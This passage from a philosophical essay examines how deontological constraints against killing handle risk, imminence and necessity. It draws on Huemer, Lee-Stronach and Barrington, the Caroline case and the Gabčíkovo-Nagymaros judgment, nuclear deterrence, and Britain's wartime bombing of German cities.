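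Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* by appealing to individualism, roughly the idea that a constraint protects people one at a time. On this approach, each skier's risk is considered separately, and shooting the second does not increase the risk to the first. This fits how many deontologists think about rights, since a victim's complaint is about what happened to that victim.

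But a limit on the risk to each person can have terrible results. Huemer imagines a soldier trying to end a just war. If the limit is 10%, the soldier may not end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But the soldier may end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. This is certain to kill a million innocent people, but it exposes each inhabitant of the ten cities to a risk of only 10%. An individualist therefore needs some additional rule against killing people who aren't identified in advance.

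Huemer argues that absolutists who distinguish intended from foreseen deaths still need a probability threshold, even though people usually know their own intentions when they don't know what will happen. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government into surrender. The pilot could say that the plan only required killing the inhabitants, and would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn the bombing, an absolutist has to say that it is wrong to intentionally kill people who are probably innocent, and then say how probable their innocence must be.

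One commenter on Huemer's post defends Anscombe by distinguishing between punishing someone you know is innocent and knowing that you have punished some innocent person. Similarly, sensible people know that some of their beliefs are false, but they don't believe anything they know to be false. The distinction shows that Anscombe's rule doesn't condemn every criminal court, but not how much doubt about a particular defendant's guilt is acceptable.

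Huemer's solution is to give up absolute constraints. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight *W* against an act, a violation with probability *p* has weight *p* × *W*. A constraint worth 1,000 lives would then count as 6 lives for each skier and 12 for both, so the two shootings have no limit to exceed. But multiplying in this way also seems to justify the killing that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 5 million. Deontologists can avoid that result by setting a floor, but floors cause the kind of problems Huemer describes.

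### Three ways to model a constraint under risk

Some of Jackson and Smith's critics attribute the problem to the mathematics used to represent constraints. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2017) argue that absolutists can answer their critics within ordinary expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach (2018) works out two models in detail in *Morality Under Risk*.

In the first, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars and believes that no amount of pleasure for passengers could justify a pedestrian's death. The model ranks safety above pleasure instead of giving a death infinite weight. The official chooses the option with the better expected result for safety and considers pleasure only to break a tie. To keep tiny risks from deciding everything, the official ignores any possibility that is much less likely than the alternative,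 for example by more than 99 to 1.

Lee-Stronach would vary the cutoff by situation, choosing whichever one gives the best results when people follow it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. This answers the complaint that any cutoff is arbitrary. But if the cutoff depends on the stakes, it should be very low when billions of lives are in danger, so it offers little protection in the cases where the expected-loss reading causes the most trouble.

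The other model puts a ceiling on the value of lesser goods. Saving a life is worth 10 units. The total value of curing headaches rises with the number cured but never reaches 10. Saving a life for certain is therefore always better than curing any number of headaches. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, so it can be better to cure headaches worth 5 units than to take that chance.

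A threshold deontologist could adapt this model to killing. Suppose that a constraint is worth 1,000 lives, and that the value of saving people approaches the equivalent of 100,000 lives as more are saved, but never reaches it. If a killing has a 1% chance of saving people, its expected value is always less than 1,000 lives, so no number of lives would justify it. This produces a floor of 1% without a jump, because the number of lives needed to justify the killing rises without limit as the probability falls towards 1%.

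The ceiling creates its own problems. Saving eight billion people would count for little more than saving ten million, and a certain rescue of ten million could count for more than a 99% chance of saving everybody. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* applies the ceiling only when doing good competes with doing what is right, which would prevent such results in ordinary rescues. Its justification is that the moral value of doing good partly depends on not doing wrong to achieve it. Someone who kills to save humanity may deserve less credit for saving it, but survival is worth just as much to the people saved.

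It is also unclear whether a person's past actions should count. In one of Lee-Stronach's examples, a donor who has already paid to cure thousands of headaches receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, curing more headaches is worth almost nothing, and the money should go to a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life. Otherwise, it should go to curing more headaches. For killing, the question is whether someone who has already saved a million people needs a better reason to kill than someone who has saved nobody.

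Barrington's model instead rounds off the expected number of violations. Driving to the supermarket carries a tiny risk of killing someone, which rounds to zero, so the driver may consider the benefits of the trip. Suppose the model rounds to the nearest tenth of a killing. A 4% risk of killing one person then rounds to zero, while a 6% risk rounds to 0.1, so no benefit can justify it if a safer option is available.

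Barrington prefers this to ignoring small probabilities because it takes account of how many people might die. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people means 1,000 expected deaths, which does not round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely for someone who has already taken some risks, to stop people from dividing a large risk into many small ones. The rounding then depends on the risks a person has taken before, just as the standard of proof for Huemer's jurors depends on the trials they have served in before.

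The model has another odd consequence, which Barrington accepts. In one hypothetical case, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't. If it isn't, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. A 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger. Yet if he knew whether the loaded chamber was in position, he shouldn't pull the trigger in either case. The constraint would forbid killing her if it was, and he would have no reason to frighten her if it wasn't.

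Barrington explains that Ronnie is both free of the constraint and able to do some good only while he is uncertain. So Ronnie has a reason not to check the revolver, since once he checked he would not shoot, whatever he found. It would be strange for a rule about killing to reward people for avoiding information.

Barrington rounds only the probability of a violation. Once an act's risk of killing someone rounds to zero, whether to do it depends on its expected value, so a 1 in 8 million chance of preventing extinction could still justify a 4% risk of killing an innocent person.

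### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The expected-loss problem belongs to a wider dispute about tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. In Pascal's Mugging, a well-known example, a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that the promise is true, the stranger can name a benefit large enough to give handing over the wallet the higher expected value. If thresholds count expected lives, a stranger could use the same method to persuade someone to commit murder. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes would both defeat the mugger and let absolutists take ordinary risks.

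But ignoring tiny probabilities also causes a problem, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose someone starts with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly exchanges it for one that is ten times as large but 1% less likely. Each exchange seems worthwhile, but after 2,000 of them the person has only about a 1 in 540 million chance of receiving an unimaginably large benefit. In their terms, someone who accepts every exchange is "reckless", and someone who refuses at some point is "timid", because they turn down a vastly larger benefit to avoid a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the problems of recklessness arise even without expected utility theory.

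A probability floor and a ceiling on the value of saving lives are both forms of timidity, but a threshold deontologist need not be timid about everything. They could agree that a government should spend as much to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 million as to save 1,000 people, and still deny that anyone may kill an innocent person for so small a chance. The limit would then be part of the constraint, not part of a general theory of how to value risky outcomes. Breaking a constraint gravely wrongs someone who has not agreed to it, so it is reasonable to require a better chance of success than for spending money.

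This still leaves the jump at the floor and the problem of two acts that meet it only when combined. But those problems affect cases near the floor, whereas the expected-loss reading without a floor would remove most constraints for anyone worried about extinction. A floor is the better option, though even a 1% floor on the reduction in risk would be very permissive. It could allow someone to kill an innocent person to lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%, although 99 out of 100 such killings would make no difference.

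## How close the catastrophe must be

Requiring a minimum probability does not rule out breaking a constraint to prevent a disaster that is almost certain but distant. Suppose the infection will definitely kill a million people, but in ten years instead of within the week. Their deaths will be just as bad, and the surgeon still needs the patient's antibody to prevent them. Yet few people would accept killing the patient today. Walzer would say this was not a supreme emergency, because he thinks the danger must be imminent as well as extreme.

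### Why closeness might matter

The usual explanation is that closeness stands in for two other conditions, necessity and good evidence. If the deaths are ten years away, researchers have time to find another donor or learn to make the antibody in a laboratory, so killing the patient is probably unnecessary. Evidence also tends to improve as a disaster gets closer, because most disasters happen only if several other events happen first. If a disaster depends on five further steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, its probability is about 33%. Once four of the steps have happened, the probability is 80%, and people can check that those four happened.

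On this account, closeness does not matter in itself. Suppose the surgeon knows that the deaths are certain, that the patient will stop producing the antibody on Friday, and that nobody will ever find a substitute, so waiting would achieve nothing. The surgeon may then do as much to prevent a million deaths ten years away as to prevent a million deaths this week.

Others think closeness matters in itself. Walzer, writing about ordinary wars, sees a great difference between killing soldiers who are already carrying out an aggressor's plans and killing soldiers who may or may not become a danger later. The second group are doing nothing wrong yet, which is a good reason to wait before attacking an enemy's army. But this can't explain why a supreme emergency has to be imminent, because the patient with the antibody and the children in a German city threaten nobody, whether the disaster is a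 week or ten years away.

On another version of this view, people in a country with police and courts may use force to defend themselves only when an attack is too close for the authorities to stop. Until then, dealing with the danger is the authorities' job. This would explain why the surgeon should report a distant epidemic to the government rather than kill anyone. This reasoning restrains governments much less because, as Walzer points out, states have no police to call.

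### The *Caroline* and the Six Day War

The best-known legal test of imminence comes from a British raid in 1837 on the *Caroline*, a steamboat carrying recruits and supplies from the United States to rebels in British-ruled Canada. On the night of December 29, a British force crossed the border, drove off the crew and set the ship on fire. The British minister in Washington called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, who became Secretary of State in 1841, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

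The two governments settled the matter in 1842 by agreeing that an overpowering necessity could suspend the usual respect for another country's territory. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, added that the suspension must last "for the shortest possible period" (quoted in a United Nations volume on the responsibility of states).

Webster's formula requires that the attack be close, that the defender have no other means, and that there be no time to think. Walzer objects that this would permit little more than a reflex, like throwing up one's arms before a blow lands, whereas governments that expect a war often spend days or weeks deciding what to do. The formula suits supreme emergencies even less, because Walzer's wager requires leaders to look for alternatives, which they could not do without time to deliberate.

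Walzer puts Webster's reflex at one end of a spectrum and preventive war at the other. A preventive war responds to a distant danger, typically a neighbour's growing strength. Its defenders used to argue that the balance of power protected Europe's liberty, and that fighting before the balance tipped meant smaller losses than fighting afterwards. Walzer's example is the War of the Spanish Succession, which Britain and its allies fought because they feared that France would dominate Europe after a grandson of Louis XIV inherited the Spanish throne in 1700. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel drew up criteria for preventive war with this case in mind, but even he concluded that the allies had been too suspicious. Power is always shifting, so a rule that allowed preventive wars could lead to one war after another.

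Walzer draws his own line between the two ends, at what he calls "sufficient threat". A state may strike first when three conditions hold:

1. The enemy clearly intends to injure it.
2. The enemy is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger.
3. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer thinks Israel met all three conditions in June 1967. In the previous three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that in any war it would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first. But Egypt could keep its regular troops on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so delay helped Egypt. American intelligence analysts expected Israel to win even if Egypt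 struck first, so it is less clear than Walzer suggests that Israel met the third condition.

Imminence is supposed to stand in for evidence of danger and for necessity, and these conditions come close to requiring those two things directly. The enemy's intentions and preparations are evidence of the danger, and the third condition is a form of necessity. But these are conditions for starting a war against an army, so meeting them allowed Israel to bomb Egypt's airfields but would not have allowed it to bomb the residential districts of Cairo.

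### Necessity in international law

International law has a separate rule for states that break their obligations in an emergency. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set it out in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously damage an essential interest of other states or of the international community. It may not plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency or if the obligation it broke excludes that defense.

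The commission's commentary gives several examples. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because it feared hunters would exterminate the seals. Russia said it had to act at once because the hunting season was about to begin, though extermination may have been further off.

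The commentary also describes the classic abuse of the plea, when Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. Article 25 is not meant to decide when states may use force. *Necessity defence*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, confirms that the law of war excludes the plea except where a rule explicitly allows it. A government could not use Article 25 to defend bombing a city, but the rule has led judges to explain what "imminent" means.

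The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on part of the project in 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the dams would endanger Budapest's drinking water and the floodplain's plants and animals. The court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest but rejected Hungary's plea.

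The judges said that imminence means "immediacy" or "proximity" and that fear of a possible danger is not enough. But they added that a long-term peril might count as imminent once it was clear that the harm, "however far off it might be", was no less "certain and inevitable".

Hungary could not show this. A committee of its own academy of sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of measurements after construction. Hungary also had other ways to deal with the dangers, such as adding gravel to the riverbed and treating river water for Budapest, even if these cost more. The judges added that Hungary had helped cause its own predicament. It had signed the treaty after many studies of the project, and had asked for the work to go faster only three months before suspending it.

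The judgment supports the view that closeness stands in for evidence, since enough certainty can replace closeness. "Inevitable" has to mean inevitable unless someone acts, or there would be no point in breaking the treaty. The requirement that no other means be available excludes many distant dangers. A flood that is certain to come in fifty years does not justify desperate measures today if a government can build a dyke at any time in the next forty years. But certainty is a very demanding standard. A disaster ten years away with a 60% probability would fail it, even if this were the last year in which anyone could prevent the disaster.

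Governments can act on much weaker evidence when they do not have to break an obligation. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty to regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against irreversible harm. Hungary wrongly treated similar uncertainty as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

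### The last chance to prevent the harm

Some governments and lawyers measure imminence by how close the last chance to prevent the harm is, rather than how close the harm itself is. They call this chance the "last window of opportunity". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence*, the modern approach considers how immediate and probable an attack is, how large it is likely to be, and whether there will be other opportunities to stop it. The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed factors like these in 2012 for attacks by armed groups, whose plans are hard to detect. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, observes that most arguments for acting before an attack end up requiring imminence, sometimes under another name.

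Suppose a disaster will happen in ten years unless someone prevents it. One forbidden act would prevent it, but only if someone commits it within the next two years.

| Time | If the harm must be close | If the last chance must be close |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Too early, because the harm is ten years away | Too early, because two years remain to try permissible means |
| End of year 2 | Too early, because the harm is eight years away | Possibly justified, if permissible means have failed |
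| Years 3 to 9 | Too early, then close enough, but the act no longer works | Too late |
| Year 10 | Close enough, but the act no longer works | Too late |

The best argument for the last-window test is that a rule requiring the harm itself to be close would never permit the act while it could still do any good.

The test also gives people a reason to wait. Suppose the disaster is 50% likely today, and two years of research will show for certain whether it is coming. If the act would work just as well in two years, waiting loses nothing and has a 50% chance of avoiding a pointless killing.

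The choice is harder if waiting makes the act less effective. Suppose the act has an 80% chance of working now and a 60% chance in two years. Acting now lowers the risk of disaster by 40 percentage points. Waiting for the research, and acting only if the disaster is coming, lowers it by 30 points on average. If a million lives are at stake, acting now saves 100,000 more expected lives than waiting, so someone whose threshold was 1,000 expected lives would kill today, with a 50% chance that there was nothing to prevent. When the chance of success falls gradually like this, there is no single last chance to act, and at every stage someone can argue for acting a little sooner.

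A more basic problem is that the closeness of the last chance indicates only that acting is necessary, whereas the closeness of the harm also indicated that the evidence was good. At the end of the second year, the disaster is still eight years away, and in that time a hostile government could fall or someone could discover an unexpected remedy. The research in the example settles the matter, but real forecasts seldom become certain eight years ahead. Anyone who uses the last-window test therefore needs a separate and demanding standard of evidence, though perhaps not certainty. Without one, the test would allow people to act on a guess merely because they were running out of time.

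### Whether the test permits preventive war

Critics object that the last-window test in effect permits preventive war, since a government can nearly always say that a rival will be harder to stop later. *Taming the Doctrine of PreEmption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, places anticipatory and preventive self-defence on a continuum in time. At the near end, a state must be virtually certain when, where and by whom it will be attacked, a requirement that does not apply at the far end. A last-window test with a weak standard of evidence would permit wars at the far end.

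Walzer made a similar objection to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He called it a preventive war because Iraq was not about to attack anyone. President George W. Bush's government feared weapons that Iraq might have or acquire. Walzer accepted that weapons of mass destruction narrow the gap between preventive war and a justified first strike, because a state that waits for clear signs of an attack may have no time to respond. He discussed Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as a possible example. The threat was distant, but bombing the reactor after it started up would have endangered people for miles around.

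By contrast, inspections, an embargo and no-fly zones were already containing Iraq in 2003, and Walzer wanted other countries to help tighten them. If these measures were working, waiting did not greatly increase the risk, so the war failed his third condition. The invaders then found no stockpiles of the weapons they had feared. Even Osirak is a weaker example than it seems, because Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret. The raid removed one reactor without ending the danger. People can easily mistake the last chance to use a particular method for the last chance to prevent a disaster.

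The same dispute arose when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* used Bethlehem's factors to defend the twelve-day war, arguing that an Iranian nuclear attack would have been catastrophic and that Israel was unlikely to get another chance to remove the threat with less harm to bystanders. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt thought the law on acting before an attack had changed profoundly. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) replied that at most four states had explicitly called the test lawful, while 120 had explicitly rejected it.

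Counting governments cannot settle the moral question, but later events make the claim about Israel's last chance harder to assess. By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran and had written to the United Nations Security Council to justify its attack. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues that the letter fails to identify a legal basis. Either the chance to use force had not been disappearing in June 2025, or Israel's attack had created a new one. In both cases, a government that claims to have one last chance may make the same claim again within a year.

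These disputes are about attacking another state's forces and facilities. Killing innocent people because time is running out requires better evidence than such an attack does, since the victims have done nothing to create the danger.

### Nuclear deterrence as a permanent emergency

Britain's supreme emergency lasted about two years, but in chapter 17 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer describes one with no end in sight. States with nuclear weapons try to deter attacks by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities. Walzer agrees with the theologian Paul Ramsey that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to threaten it and mean it, so a government that relies on this kind of deterrence is committed to murder. But a state that makes no such threat cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can safely disarm alone, though both would be better off if both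 did. Walzer concludes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", and that deterrence is a bad way of coping with it but perhaps the only practical one.

A nuclear attack could come at any time, even if none is now being prepared, and it would then be too late to find another defence. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance on an average day is then about 1 in 36,000, but over fifty years it is about 40%. The danger is therefore never imminent if the word means likely to happen soon, but always imminent if it means that the harm could happen at any moment.

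Walzer thinks this emergency may justify the threat, which kills nobody, but that nuclear war itself will always be unacceptable. Destroying the enemy's cities after deterrence had failed would serve no purpose. Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Walzer replies that the babies would suffer terribly, whereas people under a nuclear threat lead normal lives. He also says that a supreme emergency is never a stable position, and that governments must seize any opportunity to escape it, and even take risks to do so.

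Even with these limits, a permanent emergency weakens the doctrine. The requirement of imminence was supposed to keep the exception short, as Ashburton had insisted in the *Caroline* case, and Walzer could condemn the later bombing of German cities because Britain's emergency had ended by then. If an emergency is permanent, the old rule never comes back into force. Governments train people to carry out the forbidden act, and the public gets used to the idea. Walzer observes that deterrence is easy to live with because it hurts nobody.

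Walzer's argument was mainly about the United States and the Soviet Union, but the weapons remained after the Cold War ended. Governments did take some of their opportunities to reduce their arsenals, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Yet nine countries now have nuclear weapons, more than when he wrote.

The longer an emergency lasts, the harder it is to claim there was no time for anything else. In the first years of the nuclear age, governments could plausibly say they had no alternative to deterrence. After eighty years, the lack of an alternative is partly their own doing, and neither Article 25 nor Walzer's argument about Hiroshima excuses people who help create their own emergency. A government can answer that it cannot disarm safely until others do, which may justify keeping some weapons but not refusing to negotiate.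 Walzer does not say how much risk a state must take to escape the emergency, so a cautious government could accept his whole argument and never disarm.

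## Whether breaking the rule would work: the British bombing of cities and the atomic bomb project

Even a government that faces a probable and imminent catastrophe has to judge whether the forbidden act would prevent it and whether anything else would. Two decisions from the Second World War partly show how well people make that judgement. Britain bombed German cities, which its leaders saw as their only way to strike at Germany. Scientists in the United States built the atomic bomb, many of them because they feared that Germany would build one first. The scientists did not break a constraint as the bomber crews did, because building a weapon does not itself kill anyone. But they too acted on a belief about a terrible danger, and the work went on after they learned that it did not exist.

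### The order to attack morale

Walzer dates Britain's change of policy to November 1940, after the German raid on Coventry. Webster and Frankland's official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive against Germany* (1961), puts it two weeks before that raid, when the danger of invasion was receding.

After the first German bombs fell on central London in August 1940, Churchill suggested spreading British bombs as widely as possible over German cities. The Air Staff, who planned the air force's operations, resisted because they believed their crews were hitting precise targets. Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, agreed with Churchill and proposed answering each indiscriminate raid on a British town with one on a German town. On September 30 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command that the immediate threat of invasion had receded. Portal took charge of the whole air force a few days later,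 and in late October a draft order described the moment as "particularly opportune" for an attack on German morale. The final order of October 30 made oil plants and morale the two main targets. Crews were to start fires in a town and then bomb the fires, so that firefighters could not put them out.

The first order to attack morale therefore came when the most immediate danger had eased and aircraft were free for other work, which makes it hard to see the order as a last-minute act of desperation. This does not refute Walzer, because the emergency he describes is the prospect of a final Nazi victory in Europe, which was still real in October 1940.

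Britain's leaders also probably did not see the bombing as a terrible exception to a rule they accepted. They never openly admitted aiming at civilians, mainly because they believed the British and American publics would not support it. Throughout the war they described the ruin of German cities as a side effect of attacks on industry. In 1943 Portal wrote that he had been telling people a whole industrial city was itself a military target. A minister assured the House of Lords in February 1944 that the air force had never carried out pure terror raids, and newspapers printed similar claims.

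Public opinion was more mixed than this secrecy implies. Walzer cites a 1941 poll in which about three-quarters of people in some rural northern areas, which German bombers had barely touched, wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45% in central London. In 1944 most people still believed British raids were aimed only at military targets. But after one large raid, the wartime Ministry of Information recorded particular public satisfaction at Churchill's promise that city after city would suffer the same way.

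The secrecy does not prove that ministers saw no emergency, because governments sometimes hide acts they sincerely think necessary. But it prevented the public from asking whether the emergency was over. If people had known that their government was killing civilians because it had no other way to avoid defeat, they could have expected it to stop once it had another way.

### The Butt Report

Bomber Command flew mainly at night because its losses by day had been too heavy. In December 1939, only 10 of 22 bombers returned from one daylight attack on the German coast. But at night the crews could seldom find their targets. Richard Peirse, who succeeded Portal at Bomber Command, estimated in October 1940 that one aircraft in three found the target on shorter flights and one in five on longer ones.

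In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a member of the War Cabinet's secretariat, examined more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken on night raids in June and July. He concluded that only a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten, and on moonless nights it was one in fifteen. Including the many aircraft that set out but did not attack would have lowered the overall figure to little more than one in five. Even a crew that came within five miles could easily drop its bombs in open country.

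Peirse found the report hard to believe because he thought he knew how much damage his aircraft had done. Robert Saundby, his senior staff officer, suggested that squadrons gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, but Arthur Harris, Peirse's successor, later said that squadrons gave the cameras to their best crews. Portal suspected that the figures were wrong but agreed that the problem was urgent, and the air force began to take navigation much more seriously.

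The report also changed what the air force aimed at. If crews could not hit a railway yard, Britain could either stop bombing Germany at night or choose a target large enough to hit, which meant a city. Evidence that the bombing was failing thus became a reason to bomb in a way that would kill more civilians.

The air force's planners then tried to calculate how much bombing they would need. They estimated that the raid on Coventry had reduced the city's activity by 63%, and that it took 35 days to recover. They assumed that six such raids would put a town beyond recovery, and that 4,000 heavy bombers could destroy 43 German towns with a total population of 15 million. In September 1941 Portal told Churchill that a force of this size could break Germany in six months.

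Churchill had said a year earlier that only the bombers could win the war, but he now replied that the war had shown the effects of bombing to be greatly exaggerated and that German raids had strengthened the British people. He would predict only "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance". Portal answered that if this was true, Britain needed a new strategy. Churchill did not offer one, but reminded Portal that the air force's prewar forecasts had led the government to prepare hundreds of thousands of hospital beds for air-raid casualties, who never needed more than 6,000. He still confirmed that the bomber force would keep growing, because it was Britain's best means of damaging German morale.

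Walzer's wager assumes that without the bombing, Germany's eventual defeat would have become much less likely. By the autumn of 1941, Churchill, who had to make the wager, was not sure of this. In November, after Bomber Command lost 37 of 400 aircraft in one night, the Cabinet told it to save its strength for the spring. So for three months in the middle of Walzer's two-year emergency, Britain cut back the bombing because it was achieving too little to justify the losses.

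### Cherwell's forecast

An order of February 14, 1942 lifted the restrictions and made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the primary target. Six weeks later Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, supplied a calculation in support of the policy. It went as follows:

1. One ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. Each new bomber will carry about three tons and fly about 14 raids before it is lost. It will therefore drop about 40 tons, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
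3. Britain will build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs hit built-up areas, that is about 200,000 tons.
4. This is enough to make most of the 22 million people in Germany's 58 largest towns homeless, or about a third of the country's population.

Cherwell thought people minded losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives, and he had little doubt that bombing on this scale would break the Germans' spirit.

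Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Air Staff, disputed Cherwell's numbers. He expected Britain to build 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000. He also pointed out that if all of them had flown their 14 raids by the middle of 1943, all would have been lost, and the force would be no larger than when it started. He thought it unsafe to assume that more than a quarter of the bombs would find their targets. By his estimate, only 50,000 tons would fall on built-up areas, a quarter of what Cherwell needed. At Cherwell's own rate, that would make 5 to 10 million people homeless. Even this may be too high. Some bombs will fall on ruins, so 40 tons do not necessarily destroy 40 times as many homes as one ton.

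Cherwell replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to spare Churchill the arithmetic, and that the effects would be catastrophic even on Tizard's figures. Tizard agreed that the damage might be catastrophic but denied that it would be decisive. He told the minister for air that he did not fundamentally disagree with the policy, but he feared that Britain would lose the war in some other way while it pursued a bombing campaign too small to win. Walzer suggests that the scientists who attacked Cherwell's figures may have had moral objections, but he has found no record that they stated any.

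The dispute hardly touched the weakest part of the forecast, the claim that losing their homes would break people's spirit. Writing on March 30, Cherwell cited an analysis of German raids on Birmingham and Hull and mentioned signs of strain in Hull, but the main results of the government's study of the two cities came a week later. He did already have some figures on casualties, bomb tonnage and housing density from the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, who worked on the study. Butt (1942) had written to Zuckerman in February to ask how they were defined. Zuckerman and Bernal's *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids* (1942), dated April 7, described the interference with work and morale in Birmingham as low. The Ministry of Home Security's *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), which covered both cities, followed the next day.

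The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of its official history of the air war, reports that closer study of the British cities Cherwell cited had found no panic, and that air raids had cost Hull and Birmingham no more than 5% of their production. An officer who had concluded from a study of Bristol that morale was more vulnerable than factories then admitted that he had been wrong. Portal and Harris were not persuaded and preferred reports from prisoners of war, neutral newspapers and secret agents, which suggested that German morale might crack.

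The government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to settle what bombing could achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. His report of May 1942 listed the uncertainties without resolving them, and both sides quoted it selectively. Ten days later, Harris sent a thousand bombers to Cologne and heavily damaged about a third of the city. Webster and Frankland think that Bomber Command's successes that spring decisively influenced policy. But Tizard had doubted that wrecking cities would decide the war, and the Cologne raid showed only that the air force could wreck one. Four raids on Rostock in April had destroyed 70% of its old town, yet the aircraft factory there was back at full production within three days.

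### Whether there was an alternative

*Airpower in 20th Century* notes that German morale did not collapse, and according to Bellamy, German production in July 1944 was more than three times what it had been in February 1942. But production might have grown even faster without the bombing. Singleton also expected the raids to tie down fighters, guns and men that Germany could otherwise have used against the Soviet Union. This counts in favour of bombing cities, but raids on oil plants and railways would have tied down defenders too. Walzer reports that many experts think the war might have ended sooner if the air force had concentrated more on targets such as oil refineries.

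A defender of the decision can say that nobody could have known all this in 1940 or 1941. France had fallen, and the British army could not return to the continent until something had weakened Germany. After June 1941, bombing was also the most visible way to show the Soviet Union that it had an ally in the West. No country had ever tried a bombing campaign on the scale Portal wanted. The raids on Hull and Birmingham were much lighter than the ones he planned, so he could reasonably argue that British endurance was a poor guide to how long Germans would hold out. Night crews could then hit nothing smaller than a city, and the only alternative to bombing cities was to wait for better equipment.

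Yet the bombers could also help fight the German submarines that, in early 1942, were sinking the ships Britain depended on. Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, warned that Britain would lose the war if it lost at sea, and he wanted long-range bombers to help prevent that. Tizard and Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led operational research for the air force's maritime branch, also wanted Bomber Command to do more against submarines. The Air Ministry replied that its bombers lacked the necessary radar, that fitting it would take months, and that bombing German ports and industrial cities would do more to weaken the submarine fleet.

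The Air Ministry may have been right about the radar. But if the same aircraft could, with some delay, have protected the country's food and fuel without breaking any constraint, killing civilians was not the last resort against defeat. Bombing seemed to be the only option largely because the air force was looking for a way to win, and hunting submarines could only keep Britain from losing. In 1942, winning and avoiding defeat required different uses of the same aircraft, and Walzer's exception covers only avoiding defeat.

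### Bombing after the danger had passed

Britain's bombing did not rise and fall with the danger the country was in.

| Date | State of the war | Bombing policy |
|---|---|---|
| September to October 1940 | The immediate threat of invasion recedes | Civilian morale becomes one of two main targets |
| June to December 1941 | The Soviet Union and the United States enter the war | The Cabinet cuts back the bombing to save aircraft |
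| February 1942 | Singapore falls to Japan, and submarines are sinking British ships | Civilian morale becomes the primary target |
| July to September 1942 | Churchill says that other ways of winning have opened | Churchill orders an increase from 32 squadrons to 50 |
| January 1943 | A German army is close to surrender at Stalingrad | Allied leaders at Casablanca agree on a combined bombing offensive |
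| February 1945 | Germany is close to defeat | British and American bombers destroy Dresden |

In July 1942 Churchill said that bombing was no longer the only way to win, but that it would be a mistake to abandon it. He wanted "severe, ruthless bombing" on an ever-increasing scale. About nine-tenths of the bombs that Bomber Command dropped during the war, on targets of all kinds, fell after the end of 1942. A policy that had begun as the only means of victory continued because it was one useful means among several, and, as Walzer argues, that usefulness could not justify killing civilians.

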